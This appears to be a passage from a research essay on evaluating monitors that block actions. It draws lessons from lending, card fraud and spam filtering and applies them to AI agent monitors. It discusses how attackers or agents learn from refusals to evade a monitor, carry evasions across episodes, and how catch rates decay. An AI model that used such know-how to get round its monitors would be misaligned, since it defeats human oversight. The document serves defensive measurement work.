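An alternative to letting fraud through on purpose is to try to estimate the missing outcomes statistically. Lenders have done this for decades with reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. Most of the outcomes can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications from 2012 in data from the American lender LendingClub, which rejected 337,277 of them, or 86%.

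*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, so one judge may release a defendant whom another would jail. A payment gate with one threshold doesn't allow this comparison, because no more lenient gate approves the payments it blocks. In automated cryptocurrency trading, the subject of *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a program that rejects a trade can still track the market afterward. But when a payment is blocked, nobody can observe whether the cardholder would have disputed it.

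The best test of reject inference uses loans that a lender approved at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,967 such loans from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted normally. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that about 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have fallen that far behind and the rest would have repaid.

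Kozodoi and colleagues then checked how well a lender could judge its model without the random sample. When they used only accepted borrowers, their estimate of the model's AUC was typically off by 0.12, a large error given that guessing already scores 0.5. Weighting the accepted borrowers to resemble all applicants didn't help, and the typical error was 0.13. They point out that some kinds of applicant appear only among the rejected, so no accepted borrowers can be weighted to represent them.

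Their own method repeatedly assigns random outcomes to rejected applicants according to each applicant's estimated risk. It cut the typical error to 0.01, but it depends on reasonable risk estimates for those applicants, and only the random sample could confirm that it had worked. The gains in training were smaller. The best method raised the model's AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, and the researchers call reject inference a difficult problem with modest potential.

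*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them, and concludes that the data can't determine what the correction is meant to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while the catch rate collapses. This could easily happen with the German data, because only 169 of the 4,000 accepted borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be about 96% accurate on them.

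Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested weighting on card fraud, and it failed there too. In their setup, investigators phone the holders of up to 100 flagged cards a day, so the newest labels come almost entirely from suspicious payments. Weighting gave the riskiest payments the least influence, because they were the most likely to be in the sample already, and the model's alerts became less precise. Weighting worked when the researchers instead drew a random sample of payments above €500.

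Stripe's weights avoid this problem because Stripe itself sets each flagged payment's probability of going through and keeps it above zero. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes the same remedy for AI systems that learn only from the actions their own gate allows.

Another shortcut is to count every blocked payment as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) models a fraud system that retrains on these labels, and notes that they become noisy because some of the blocked payments were honest. The method also gives the gate a measured precision of 100%, however many honest payments it blocks.

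### Labels that arrive late

If disputes take two months to arrive, even a random sample can only estimate precision for payments from two months ago. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that old labels alone can't guarantee anything about current errors. The proof compares two cases with identical records so far, one where every current automatic decision is right and one where every one is wrong. No calculation on the records can tell the two cases apart, just as no log could distinguish Ray's systems A and B.

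An operator therefore has to assume a limit on how fast error rates can change. Deng's method takes an upper estimate of the error rate from random audits, then adds an allowance for each day of the audits' average age. If the audits support a rate of at most 1%, their average age is 60 days and the allowance is 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper estimate of the current rate is 1.6%. The allowance is a policy choice, and the guarantee fails if fraud changes faster than the operator assumed.

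Audits also take reviewers' time. Deng simulated them on three public data sets, assuming no change over time. The method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, but staff still reviewed 24% to 46% of cases. In a data set of cryptocurrency transactions, it automated 81% of decisions, but staff reviewed 43% of cases, so more than half of their reviews were audits of decisions the system could have made alone. Fewer audits would save work at first, but gathering enough evidence to automate anything would take longer.

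### Where the fraud went after chip cards

A pass-through sample can't measure fraud that never reaches the gate. The best-known example of fraud moving elsewhere followed the introduction of chip cards, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. A chip authenticates the card rather than scoring the payment, so it isn't a monitor, but it does block one route and leave others open. The main open route was "card-not-present" fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post.

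British banks began rolling out chip and PIN cards in 2004. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that card-not-present fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. APACS, the banks' payments association, which supplied the figures, concluded that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters to move online.

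The amounts suggest that displacement explains at most part of the fall in other card fraud. All other card fraud fell by £53.6 million, while card-not-present fraud rose by £20.4 million. Even if displacement caused the whole rise, it would account for only 38% of the fall. Card-not-present fraud was also already growing quickly, by 24% in 2004 according to The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005). At that rate, it would have reached about £87 million in the first half of 2005 even without chip cards, less than £4 million below the actual figure.

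The increase looks larger over a longer period. The 2008 totals come from Electronic Payments International and a later report by the same publication.

| UK card fraud, £ million | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Card-not-present | 150.8 | 328.4 |
| All other card fraud | about 353 | 281.5 |
| Total | about 504 | 609.9 |

Card-not-present fraud rose by about £178 million, more than twice the fall in other fraud, so displacement from other card fraud can't easily explain all of the rise. ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* reports that APACS also attributed it to the growing popularity of online shopping.

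Extending the earlier trend gives a rough test of how much chip cards contributed. ITPro reports a 243% increase from 2001 to 2008, which implies about £96 million of card-not-present fraud in 2001 and average growth of about 16% a year from 2001 to 2004. If that growth had continued, the 2008 total would have been about £277 million, some £52 million below the actual figure. If the 24% growth of 2004 had continued, the total would have been £356 million, which is above the actual figure. On these trends, chip cards could account for anywhere from nothing to about £50 million of the 2008 total, or more if growth would otherwise have slowed.

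Another kind of displacement is easier to attribute to the chip, because growth in online shopping can't explain it. British cards still had a magnetic stripe, and American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* describes criminals who used the stripe to get around the chip. This fraud is in the "all other" row of the table, so the fall in that row understates how much the chip reduced fraud in British shops. Losses at UK retailers fell by 67% from 2004 to 2009, and total card fraud fell to £440.3 million in 2009, below its level when the rollout began.

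The US switched to chip cards about a decade later, and its figures are better evidence because they include fraud rates as well as amounts. From 2015 to 2016, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Its accompanying slides show that in-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 spent, while remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. More online shopping alone would raise the amount of remote fraud but not the rate.

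The amounts also fit displacement. Counterfeit card fraud was the largest category in 2015, at $3 billion. In 2016 it fell to $2.6 billion, and the fraudulent use of card numbers overtook it at $3.46 billion. Fraud with card numbers must therefore have grown by at least about $400 million, roughly as much as counterfeiting fell. American Banker's *Noncash payments fraud is on the rise* reports that the overall rate of card fraud was nearly flat.

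Still, a single year of national figures can't show whether chip cards caused the rise in remote fraud. Card fraud was growing fast before chips were common. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that credit-card fraud rose from 14.0 million cases in 2012 to 30.4 million in 2015, and debit-card fraud from 13.7 million to 28.7 million. Some of the rise in remote fraud would probably have happened without chips. Comparing banks that issued chip cards early with banks that issued them late would be a stronger test.

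A monitor's error rates don't measure how much fraud moves to other routes. Suppose a gate stops 100 frauds and the criminals carry out 40 of them by another route. The gate's catch rate may be exactly what the log predicted, but the gate has prevented only 60 frauds. The operator can find this out only by counting the harm on every route, including those with no monitor.

### Customers who don't come back

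Blocking an honest payment can cost more than that one sale. Senthil Nathan lists lost revenue and customer churn as results of false positives at Stripe, and Manapat mentions businesses that complain when Stripe blocks their known good customers. Nathan doesn't say how many customers leave, and Manapat gives no number either, so these accounts don't show how large the harm is.

Manapat's invented figures make false declines look rarer, relative to the fraud caught, than they would be at a realistic base rate. In those figures, the gate flags 20,000 of 910,000 honest payments, or 2.2%, and 9% of all payments are fraudulent. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, only about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent. At that base rate, a gate with the same error rates would have a precision of about 7.5%, or about 12 honest payments flagged for each fraudulent one. A real gate needs a far lower false-positive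 rate to be tolerable.

A pass-through sample could also help measure the lost customers. Since chance decides which flagged payments go through, the customers who made them should be similar to those whose payments the gate blocked. An operator could compare how much the two groups buy over the next few months, including only customers with a long record to exclude most fraudsters. The difference would be the effect of a decline on later spending, which a count of false positives doesn't measure.

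### What payments have and AI agents often lack

Pass-through sampling works well for payments largely because cardholders label the fraud by reporting charges they didn't make. They have a strong reason to do so, and a bank can usually wait for their reports. The labels aren't perfect. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that a fraud nobody notices eventually counts as an honest payment, and Senthil Nathan says that businesses don't always agree on what fraud is. But when an AI agent copies a secret to the wrong place or adds a subtle flaw to a program, there may be no one like the cardholder to notice and report it.

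Payment companies also have far more flagged cases. In OpenAI's illustration of its own use, Auto-review denied seven of 10,000 actions. If OpenAI let 5% of denied actions through, it would see one outcome for about every 29,000 actions reviewed, and would need about 2.9 million actions to collect 100 outcomes. A company with that much traffic could collect them, but one with a few dozen agents might wait years for a useful estimate.

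The largest difference between payment fraud and agent monitoring is that money can usually make up for a fraudulent payment. Stripe can estimate the cost of letting a random sample of flagged payments through and decide whether the information is worth it. Money can't restore a deleted database that had no backup, so letting flagged agent actions through at random either needs extra safeguards or has to be replaced with a different method.

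An agent's blocked command is often easier to check than a blocked payment, because reviewers can judge many commands by reading them. A payment made with a stolen card can look exactly like one made by the card's owner, so investigators may have to phone the cardholder to find out who made it.

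## Spam and platform abuse: what attackers learn from being blocked

When a bank declines a stolen card, the fraudster learns that something about the payment looked wrong and can try again with a different card, amount or shop. Spammers and sellers of fake followers do this on a much larger scale. Companies have watched them adapt for years, which provides evidence of a kind of learning that the short experiments with AI agents couldn't measure.

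### What a sender learns from a block

Once a filter starts blocking, a spammer can change one thing at a time and see which version gets through. Each attempt reveals very little, but the spammer can make thousands of them for almost no money.

Many email filters move a blocked message to a spam folder without returning an error to the sender. Senders can still learn about filtering from how recipients behave. Microsoft (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours on June 1, 2026. Each message contained a tiny tracking image, so the sender could see who had opened it. People ignore plenty of mail that reaches their inbox, so an unopened message is a noisier signal than an error. But over thousands of messages, a sender could probably tell when a filter had started to catch them.

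### Blocking compared with delayed removal

A field experiment on Instagram provides the best evidence on how much the visibility of a block matters. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) studied five businesses that sell likes and followers. Customers give the service their Instagram password, and the service uses their accounts to like and follow other people. Some services, such as Boostgram, count on strangers to follow the customer back. Others, such as Hublaagram, make their customers' accounts like and follow each other. The researchers, who worked at Facebook and the University of California, San Diego, estimated that three of the five businesses together took in more than $1 million a month.

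Customers also used their accounts normally, so Instagram didn't want to block everything they did. The researchers looked only at traffic from the few networks the services used, and set a daily limit on each account's likes and follows. Where ordinary users shared a network with a service, the limit was the 99th percentile of those users' daily activity, so only about 1% of them should have exceeded it on any day. On networks only the services used, the limit was much stricter.

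Instagram responded to actions above the limit with either immediate blocking, in which the like or follow failed, or delayed removal, in which a follow went through and Instagram removed it a day later. The researchers couldn't apply delayed removal to likes.

In 2017, researchers tested how the services reacted when Instagram acted on their follows. They divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, Instagram blocked follows immediately for one group, removed them after a delay for another, and left a third as a control. The researchers then extended the treatments to 90% of accounts for two more weeks.

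| Response to follows above the limit | Share of accounts | Duration | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate blocking | 10% | Six weeks | Services dropped below the limit at once, then kept probing it |
| Delayed removal | 10% | Six weeks | None |
| Delayed removal | 90% | One week | None |
| Immediate blocking | 90% | One week | Services cut back to the limit |

The services reacted to blocked follows so quickly and similarly that the researchers concluded the reactions were automated. They also found that publicly available code for one service included a way to detect blocks. Only Hublaagram reacted to blocked likes during the six-week test, and it took about three weeks, perhaps because it first had to write code to detect them.

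For several more months, Instagram kept blocking likes and removing follows after a delay. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks, where the blocking rule didn't apply. But Hublaagram still couldn't deliver reliably, and after a few months it stopped taking payments and listed everything as "out of stock". Instalex and Instazood, two related services that the researchers analyzed together, eventually moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was still removing them a day late.

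### What the gate's own records would show

Suppose a service makes 100 follows a day from one account and the monitor's limit is 40. In logging mode, the monitor flags 60 of the 100, a catch rate of 60%. When blocking starts, the service cuts back to 40 follows a day and the monitor flags none of them, so its catch rate falls to 0%.

The catch rate has fallen to zero, yet the gate is still preventing 60 follows a day, the number expected from the log. If the service then moves to another network and goes back to 100 follows a day, the gate will still flag nothing but will no longer prevent any follows. An operator who looked only at the gate's flags couldn't distinguish the two situations.

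DeKoven and colleagues could still see the services' activity because they didn't rely on the enforcement rule to find it. They identified customers by a separate method and also signed up their own accounts as paying customers. The enforcement rule used different signals, so the services could learn to avoid it while the researchers continued to observe them.

With delayed removal, the service in the example would keep making 100 follows a day and the gate would keep flagging 60. The gate's catch rate would stay at the logging-mode figure because the service would have no reason to change its behavior. A delayed response can therefore prevent harm while keeping the earlier measurements valid, provided that the harm is reversible and attackers don't notice the response.

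### Whether the services failed to notice

DeKoven and colleagues say the services didn't react to delayed removal because it was hard to detect. Another possible explanation is that it did some of the services little harm. Boostgram's customers pay for strangers to follow them back. Instagram notifies those strangers of the original follow immediately, so some of them will have followed back before Instagram removes it. The services often undo their own follows anyway, to keep only the return follows. Unfollows made up about 17% of Boostgram's actions and 25% of those by Instalex and Instazood. For these customers, Instagram may have been removing follows that the service would have removed itself.

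Hublaagram is a better test, because its customers receive follows directly and would lose them a day later. It didn't react to delayed removal either, but most of its income came from likes, so it had less reason to watch its follows closely. The researchers couldn't try delayed removal of likes, which would have been the most informative treatment.

The evidence on false positives is also weaker for delayed removal. Instagram received only a handful of complaints from legitimate users during the experiments. Users would probably notice if a follow failed immediately, but they might never notice if it was removed a day later. Hiding removals to keep attackers from adapting therefore also makes legitimate users less likely to report mistakes.

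Instagram later added an entirely visible measure. In November 2018, according to Fortune (2018), it began messaging people who had shared their login details with such apps and asking them to change their passwords. A service can adjust its software in response to a limit, but once a customer changes their password, it can't get back into the account unless the customer hands over the new one.

### When users change the spelling

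People with no software and no business to protect also adapt to visible restrictions. In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the most common hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and added warnings to others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The university's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that people largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to altered spellings. They created an average of about 40 variants for each of the 17 restricted tags.

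Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analyzed much of the same data in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*. Just over half of their 2.4 million posts contained at least one altered tag and none of the originals. More extreme alterations, which differed from the original tag by three or four characters, grew more common in the two years after the ban. On Twitter, which the researchers used for comparison, altered spellings didn't grow rapidly in the same period. This is good evidence that the restriction caused the change, rather than a fashion in spelling.

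Georgia Tech's stronger claim, that the ban made things worse, has less support. Posts with altered tags got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. But Instagram had removed banned tags from its search results, so fewer people would have found the posts that used them. Part of the difference could therefore be due to the ban successfully hiding the posts it targeted.

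Newcomers drove the shift to altered tags. They were more likely than established members to use them, and individual members used fewer over time. Many newcomers joined long after the ban, so they probably copied the new spellings instead of working them out after being blocked. A monitor's catch rate can therefore fall even among people it has never blocked, because they can copy evasions that others have worked out.

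Some filters can catch altered spellings. The researchers found 672 variants by combining simple search patterns with manual checks, and a platform could do the same. TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail* describes RETVec, a later Google model that compares characters by how they look. This makes a filter much harder to fool with symbols that resemble ordinary letters.

### A race between two delays

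*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) gives an unusually open account of such a contest, from a system that was then checking 25 billion actions a day. It divides the contest into four phases: an attack begins and spreads unnoticed, the platform detects it and builds a response, the response works for a while, and the attackers find out and change their method. The attackers try to prolong the first two phases, while the platform tries to prolong the last two.

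In one example, phishers used hijacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers disguised the text and spread it over more channels. Facebook then began using users' spam reports and the internet addresses the messages came from. That forced the phishers to obtain networks of infected computers, which cost much more than rewording a message. Stein and colleagues report that they defeated this attack but that similar ones happened all the time.

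Suppose a filter catches 90% of a campaign until the sender adapts, and 30% from then until the team retrains it. If the sender takes two days to adapt and the team takes another five to retrain, the filter catches 47% on average. If the platform hides its response, so that the sender needs ten days instead of two, the average rises to 70%. Leaving the response visible but retraining in one day also gives 70%. The logging-mode figure would be 90% in every case, so it can't be used to predict which team will do well.

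Facebook could hide its response from an attacker by showing a suspected phishing account's messages only to that account. It also accepted less accurate filters so that it could respond faster. Stein and colleagues would rather have a false-positive rate of 2% today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They add that training data becomes less relevant as attacks change.

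That is an argument against long trials in logging mode. Two weeks of logging gives a team more precise error rates, but if attackers move fast, those rates may describe attacks that have already ended. The phishing attack they use as an illustration grew for eight hours before the system detected it, and the campaign Microsoft described in 2026 lasted less than three hours.

### Why email filters still work

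Attackers don't always win in the end, because email is still usable. Most people see very little spam, although ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes a Google manager who put it at 50% to 70% of the messages Gmail receives.

The exact catch rate is harder to establish. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024) states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google can count only spam it recognizes or somebody reports, so this is an upper estimate. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) adds that a new language model helps block 20% more spam than before. The two figures must measure different things unless the volume of spam had grown, because a filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam couldn't stop 20% more.

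Google also reported that users flagged 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than in the same month a year earlier. This evidence is more useful because it comes from users rather than the filter, although reports would also fall if the scams that got through had become more convincing.

Frequent retraining is one reason for this success. Microsoft's report on April to June 2026 covers phishing pages protected by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. In the messages that sent people to these pages, no type of attachment or link remained the most common for more than a month or two. PDF attachments accounted for 63% of the attacks in April and 22% in June. Microsoft doesn't establish that filters caused the changes, but a filter that relied on April's attachment types would have been badly out of date by June. According to 9to5Google, Google's language model reviews 1,000 times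 more user-reported spam each day than before, which gives Gmail a constant supply of new labels. Spammers can't easily cut off this supply because recipients create the labels.

But attackers can try to corrupt the labels. Stein and colleagues found them manipulating user reports, and responded by limiting how many reports counted and giving more weight to reliable reporters. DeKoven and colleagues avoided a similar problem by calculating their limits once and freezing them. If they had kept updating the limits, the services could have changed what counted as normal activity. A team that frequently retrains its filter has to protect the training data too.

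Filters also last longer if they depend on things that are hard to replace. A spammer can reword a message in seconds, but a new network, a trusted account or a good sending record takes time or money to acquire. Google suspended more than 4 million advertiser accounts for scam-related activity in 2025, according to the Associated Press (2026). Losing an account is a bigger setback for a scammer than losing one ad. Email providers also set technical requirements for bulk senders. In November 2025, Gmail began rejecting more mail from senders that don't meet them, according to a blog post by the inbox-cleaning service Leave Me Alone.

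Attacking the spammers' suppliers can raise costs even more. In March 2026, Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. Phishing messages linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. The service adapted by changing its hosting and web addresses, but Microsoft described the result as only a partial recovery, and no single competitor took its place. Some of the apparent fall could be due to Microsoft failing to recognize messages from the new addresses, but that can't easily explain why all CAPTCHA-protected phishing fell by more than 80% between March and June.

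Most of the growth in malicious voice calls on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, came before the disruption and can't be a result of it. By the end of June, these calls were running at nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, but they had grown by only about 80% since January, so they must have risen more than fivefold before 2026 began. Some attackers may still have moved elsewhere after the disruption, as card fraud did.

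### Spam written by AI

Language models have made rewording even easier. According to Columbia Engineering, about 51% of spam in a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda was written with AI by April 2025. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and reduce errors, and that they hadn't changed their overall strategies.

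The sample contained only messages that Barracuda's systems had caught. It shows that AI-written spam is common and that filters can catch a lot of it, but not how much gets past them. If AI helps spam evade filters, AI-written messages could make up more than 51% of the spam that reaches inboxes.

Filters that depend mainly on wording are the most exposed. Montti's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (2026) describes Google research suggesting that filters that judge content alone may no longer be enough. Google also sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group in June, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). A spammer can't escape a lawsuit or an account suspension by rewriting the message.

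### What the defense costs

Filters need ongoing work to stay useful. The broadcaster SBS reported that a team of 30 people oversaw Facebook's system, even though it could act without human approval. Gmail delayed less than 0.05% of messages to check them more thoroughly for phishing. Honest bulk senders have to meet the same technical requirements as spammers.

Hidden responses put a different burden on honest people. If Facebook wrongly suspected an account of phishing and hid its messages, the owner might think their friends were ignoring them. An error message would at least give the owner something to appeal.

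False positives also create pressure for exemptions. *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) describes a program that Google launched on September 8, before the US midterm elections. Political committees can avoid the usual spam filtering if they verify their identity, meet security requirements, and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. The filter then no longer protects recipients from the exempted mail, and that mail no longer counts in the filter's error rates. Exempting some commands from a coding monitor has the same effect. However, a sender can lose Google's exemption by failing to meet its conditions.

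### How far this applies to AI agents

The comparison is closest for people who attack or misuse agents. Someone who wants to plant harmful instructions on a web page can subscribe to a popular coding agent and test on their own computer what its monitor refuses. These tests would not appear in the eventual victim's logs. The refusals are also more informative than anything Instagram gave the follower services, because both auto mode and Auto-review return a reason. An operator should therefore expect the catch rate against such people to fall after launch unless the monitor keeps changing too.

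Boostgram's software kept probing the limit because the business depended on it, but most ordinary agents are only trying to finish a task and will take a permitted route if they find one. An agent without memory also starts each episode with no record of earlier refusals. The monitor's error rates on such agents may differ between logging and blocking, but there is no reason for them to get steadily worse from month to month.

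An agent might still carry the lesson from one episode to the next by saving notes, and users might share wording that gets through, much as newcomers on Instagram picked up altered tags from other people's posts. Training is the most powerful way to pass the lesson on, because all copies of a model share the same weights. If a developer trains the model on episodes that contain refusals, every copy changes at once. The change would appear suddenly when a new version comes out, not as a gradual decline, so the operator would at least know when to measure again.

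Within an episode, an agent can adapt faster than the follower services did. Hublaagram took about three weeks to react to blocked likes. A language model receives the refusal as text and can try something else in its next action, without anyone writing new code.

The defenses that worked against spam carry over only partly to agents. Retraining and signals that are hard to change should still help. For example, a monitor that checks which server a command contacts will be harder to get around than one that looks for suspicious words. Delayed responses are harder to use. Instagram could undo a follow a day later with little harm done, and an operator could similarly hold an agent's outgoing email for an hour or keep copies of deleted files, but the operator can't recall a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

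Hiding a refusal from an agent also causes problems that hiding one from a spammer doesn't. The agent bases its next steps on the result, so a false report of success could lead it to build on work that doesn't exist. Sankar and colleagues found that honest agents recover from refusals more often when they get reasons. An operator could explain a refusal when the blocked action looks like an ordinary mistake, and send signs of deliberate evasion only to a human reviewer. That would work only if the monitor could tell the two apart, and an attacker who received fewer explanations than usual might guess why.

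## How to measure a monitor that is already blocking

Attackers, agents and users keep adapting after a monitor starts blocking, so the operator has to keep measuring it. Six measurement designs can replace or supplement the logging-mode figures, but none of them gives every rate.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of blocked actions | Precision | Reviewers' time | Dangerous actions the gate allowed |
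| Pass-through sample | Precision, from real outcomes | Some dangerous actions run | What agents do after a refusal |
| Reruns from saved states | Harm and task success under a retry gate | Storage and computing | Anything outside the saved state, including users |
| Random assignment of users or teams | The total effect of blocking | Harm in the group without blocking | Learning that spreads between the groups |
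| Planted violations | Catch rate on known kinds of violation | Work to build and contain them | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Testers who see the refusals | How well the monitor withstands deliberate probing | Skilled people's time | How often real attackers will try |

### Reading the blocked actions

Suppose the 100,000 actions in the invented example are one week's work. The monitor flags 679 of them on the first attempt, and 180 of those are dangerous, so its precision is 26.5%. At two minutes each, a person could read all 679 in about 23 hours. Reading a random sample of 272 first-attempt flags over eight weeks would take nine hours in total and would estimate the precision to within about five percentage points.

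That margin assumes the reviewers are always right. If they mistook one in ten of the harmless flagged actions for dangerous ones, precision would appear to be 34%. Reviewers could easily make this mistake if they know the monitor has flagged everything they are reading. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a monitor that ran in shadow mode beside an older set of rules for 30,204 calls and flagged 157 that the rules had passed. The monitor's developer manually reviewed a sample and found the flags correct, but he or she knew the monitor's verdicts, and the paper warns of confirmation bias. An operator can reduce this risk by mixing allowed actions in with the blocked ones and hiding the verdicts.

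The two systems agreed on 99.47% of calls, but both could have been wrong on some of those calls. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) cautions that block rates and disagreements between a shadow policy and an active one are not error rates. These measures can help a team find cases to investigate, but measuring errors requires independently labelled examples.

Reviewers can't measure the catch rate by reading blocked actions, and reading allowed ones is very inefficient. In the example, only 20 of the 99,321 unflagged actions are dangerous, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random every week for eight weeks would expect to find one or two.

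### Letting a few flagged actions through

If the operator instead lets through 5% of the 679 actions flagged each week, it learns the outcomes of about 272 actions over eight weeks. This again measures precision to within about five percentage points, but it allows about 72 dangerous actions to run.

Human review gives the same margin of error without the harm of letting flagged actions through, so a pass-through sample makes sense only when reviewers can't tell from reading whether a block was correct, as with payments. Because such a sample isn't an option where harm can't be undone, an operator could limit it to reversible actions, such as edits to files with backups. The result would apply only to those actions, and the monitor might be better or worse at judging others.

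### Rerunning blocked episodes from saved states

Zhao and colleagues predicted harm under retry gates by restarting agents at the point of refusal. During the original, unblocked run, their software had saved a copy of the sandbox before every step that scored above a fairly low threshold. The saving rule didn't depend on either of the gates they later tested, so they could use one log for both. The 7,200 episodes produced 16,456 saved states, which took up 441 gigabytes.

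They later calculated that 6,332 of these states, or 173 gigabytes, would have been enough to measure harm, because a gate with a fixed threshold can make its first block only at a score higher than all the earlier ones in the episode. In the four-action example, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, any threshold low enough to block the fourth action would have blocked the third, so the state before the fourth action is not needed.

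To rerun an episode, the researchers restored the saved sandbox, rebuilt the agent's context from the logged messages, and gave the agent a refusal in place of the blocked action's result. The agent then continued with the gate on. Episodes that the gate would never have interrupted kept their recorded outcomes.

A faithful rerun has to restore the state of the environment, everything the agent had read, and its remaining budget of steps and tokens. In an early version of the procedure, all ten attempts to restore an episode partway through failed their checks, but in the main runs the restored files matched the originals. For the airline tasks, the researchers rebuilt the database by repeating the recorded changes to it. These methods do not restore an outside server or a person who was waiting for an answer.

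Imperfect restoration has a limited effect on the estimated harm rate if the operator reruns only a small share of episodes. Suppose it changes the probability of harm after a refusal by at most five percentage points. The estimate is then off by at most 0.7 points if the gate interrupts 14% of episodes, and by at most about two points if it interrupts 41%. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if this error could be as large as the gap between the true harm rate and the permitted one, no number of reruns can reliably show that the gate is acceptable.

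The reruns for both gates used 31,706 agent calls, about 15% of the 204,875 used to test both gates live on all the tasks. Including the 102,779 calls used to produce the original log raises the figure to 66%. A later analysis found that a live test about a third of the size usually reached the same decisions, with about half as many calls as the log and reruns combined. Reruns therefore save calls mainly for an operator who already has the log and the saved states, although they also avoid exposing users to an untested gate.

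An operator whose monitor is already blocking could use the same method in reverse, saving the state whenever the monitor blocks an action and then running that action in an isolated copy to see what damage it does. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because all their logs came from runs without blocking. The method should work well for a command that deletes a folder, but less well for an email, because the copy would have to simulate the recipient. The saved states may contain users' data, so the operator has to control who can access them and for how long.

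### Separating a refusal's effect from chance

A restarted agent may behave differently even if nothing about its situation has changed. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this while studying what happens when an operator changes an agent's model partway through a task. The study ran two Qwen models on real software bugs. It restarted each recorded run about 30% and 70% of the way through, once with the other model and once with the same model as a control.

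After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recording in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% for the controls. Static replay evaluates later decisions as if the rest of the recording would still have happened. For these early switches, 92% to 97% of the later decisions it evaluated belonged to situations that never arose after the switch.

Gonuguntla also used the new model's own recorded run on the same task to predict whether a switch would succeed. This method missed all three actual successes and predicted two that didn't occur. Five cases are too few to measure its accuracy, and the models solved at most 3% of tasks in their original runs. The evidence that actions change is much stronger. An operator who updates an agent's model should therefore collect new episodes before forecasting how a gate will affect the agent.

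With one of the two models, more than 90% of the same-model control restarts diverged from the recording, even at zero temperature. Without these controls, a researcher could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the switch. An operator testing a gate can apply the same check by restarting each saved state twice, once with a refusal and once with the original action allowed.

### Randomizing teams instead of actions

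Reruns leave out users, who may change how they work or turn the monitor off. A live randomized trial includes these responses, but its results depend on what the operator randomizes.

Deciding at random whether the gate is on for each action fails when people or agents learn from one action to the next. Suppose that refusals teach violators to disguise their actions, which cuts the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 70%. Regular violators will all be refused eventually, and they'll then disguise their actions whether or not the gate is on. The catch rate will be 70% in both groups, so the trial will show no effect from blocking.

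Retries also distort such a trial, as they would distort a pass-through sample. If the gate is on for a random half of attempts, an agent that tries a flagged command up to three times has an 87.5% chance of getting it through.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which dividing cases into finer groups made a prediction's effect harder to detect when the future cases it affected looked quite different from the original one.

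The operator should therefore assign each user to a single group, or each team if colleagues share advice, settings or an agent's notes. Learning can still spread between groups. The services that sold Instagram followers ran many customers' accounts, so anything they learned from one account could affect the rest.

Assigning teams also gives less precise results, because actions within a team tend to be similar. Suppose 200 teams take 500 actions a week each, and the operator turns on blocking for half of the teams. If the correlation between flags within a team is 0.01, the variance is about six times what it would be if actions were independent (1 + 499 × 0.01). After one week, the 95% margin of error on the difference in false-positive rates would be about 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.10. A rise from 0.5% to 0.8% would still be barely detectable.

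The larger drawback is the harm in the teams without blocking. Over eight weeks, about 720 flagged dangerous actions would run, ten times as many as with the pass-through sample. But if the operator already plans to introduce blocking gradually, it can randomize the order of the teams. The comparison then adds no harm, because the later teams would have been unprotected during that time anyway.

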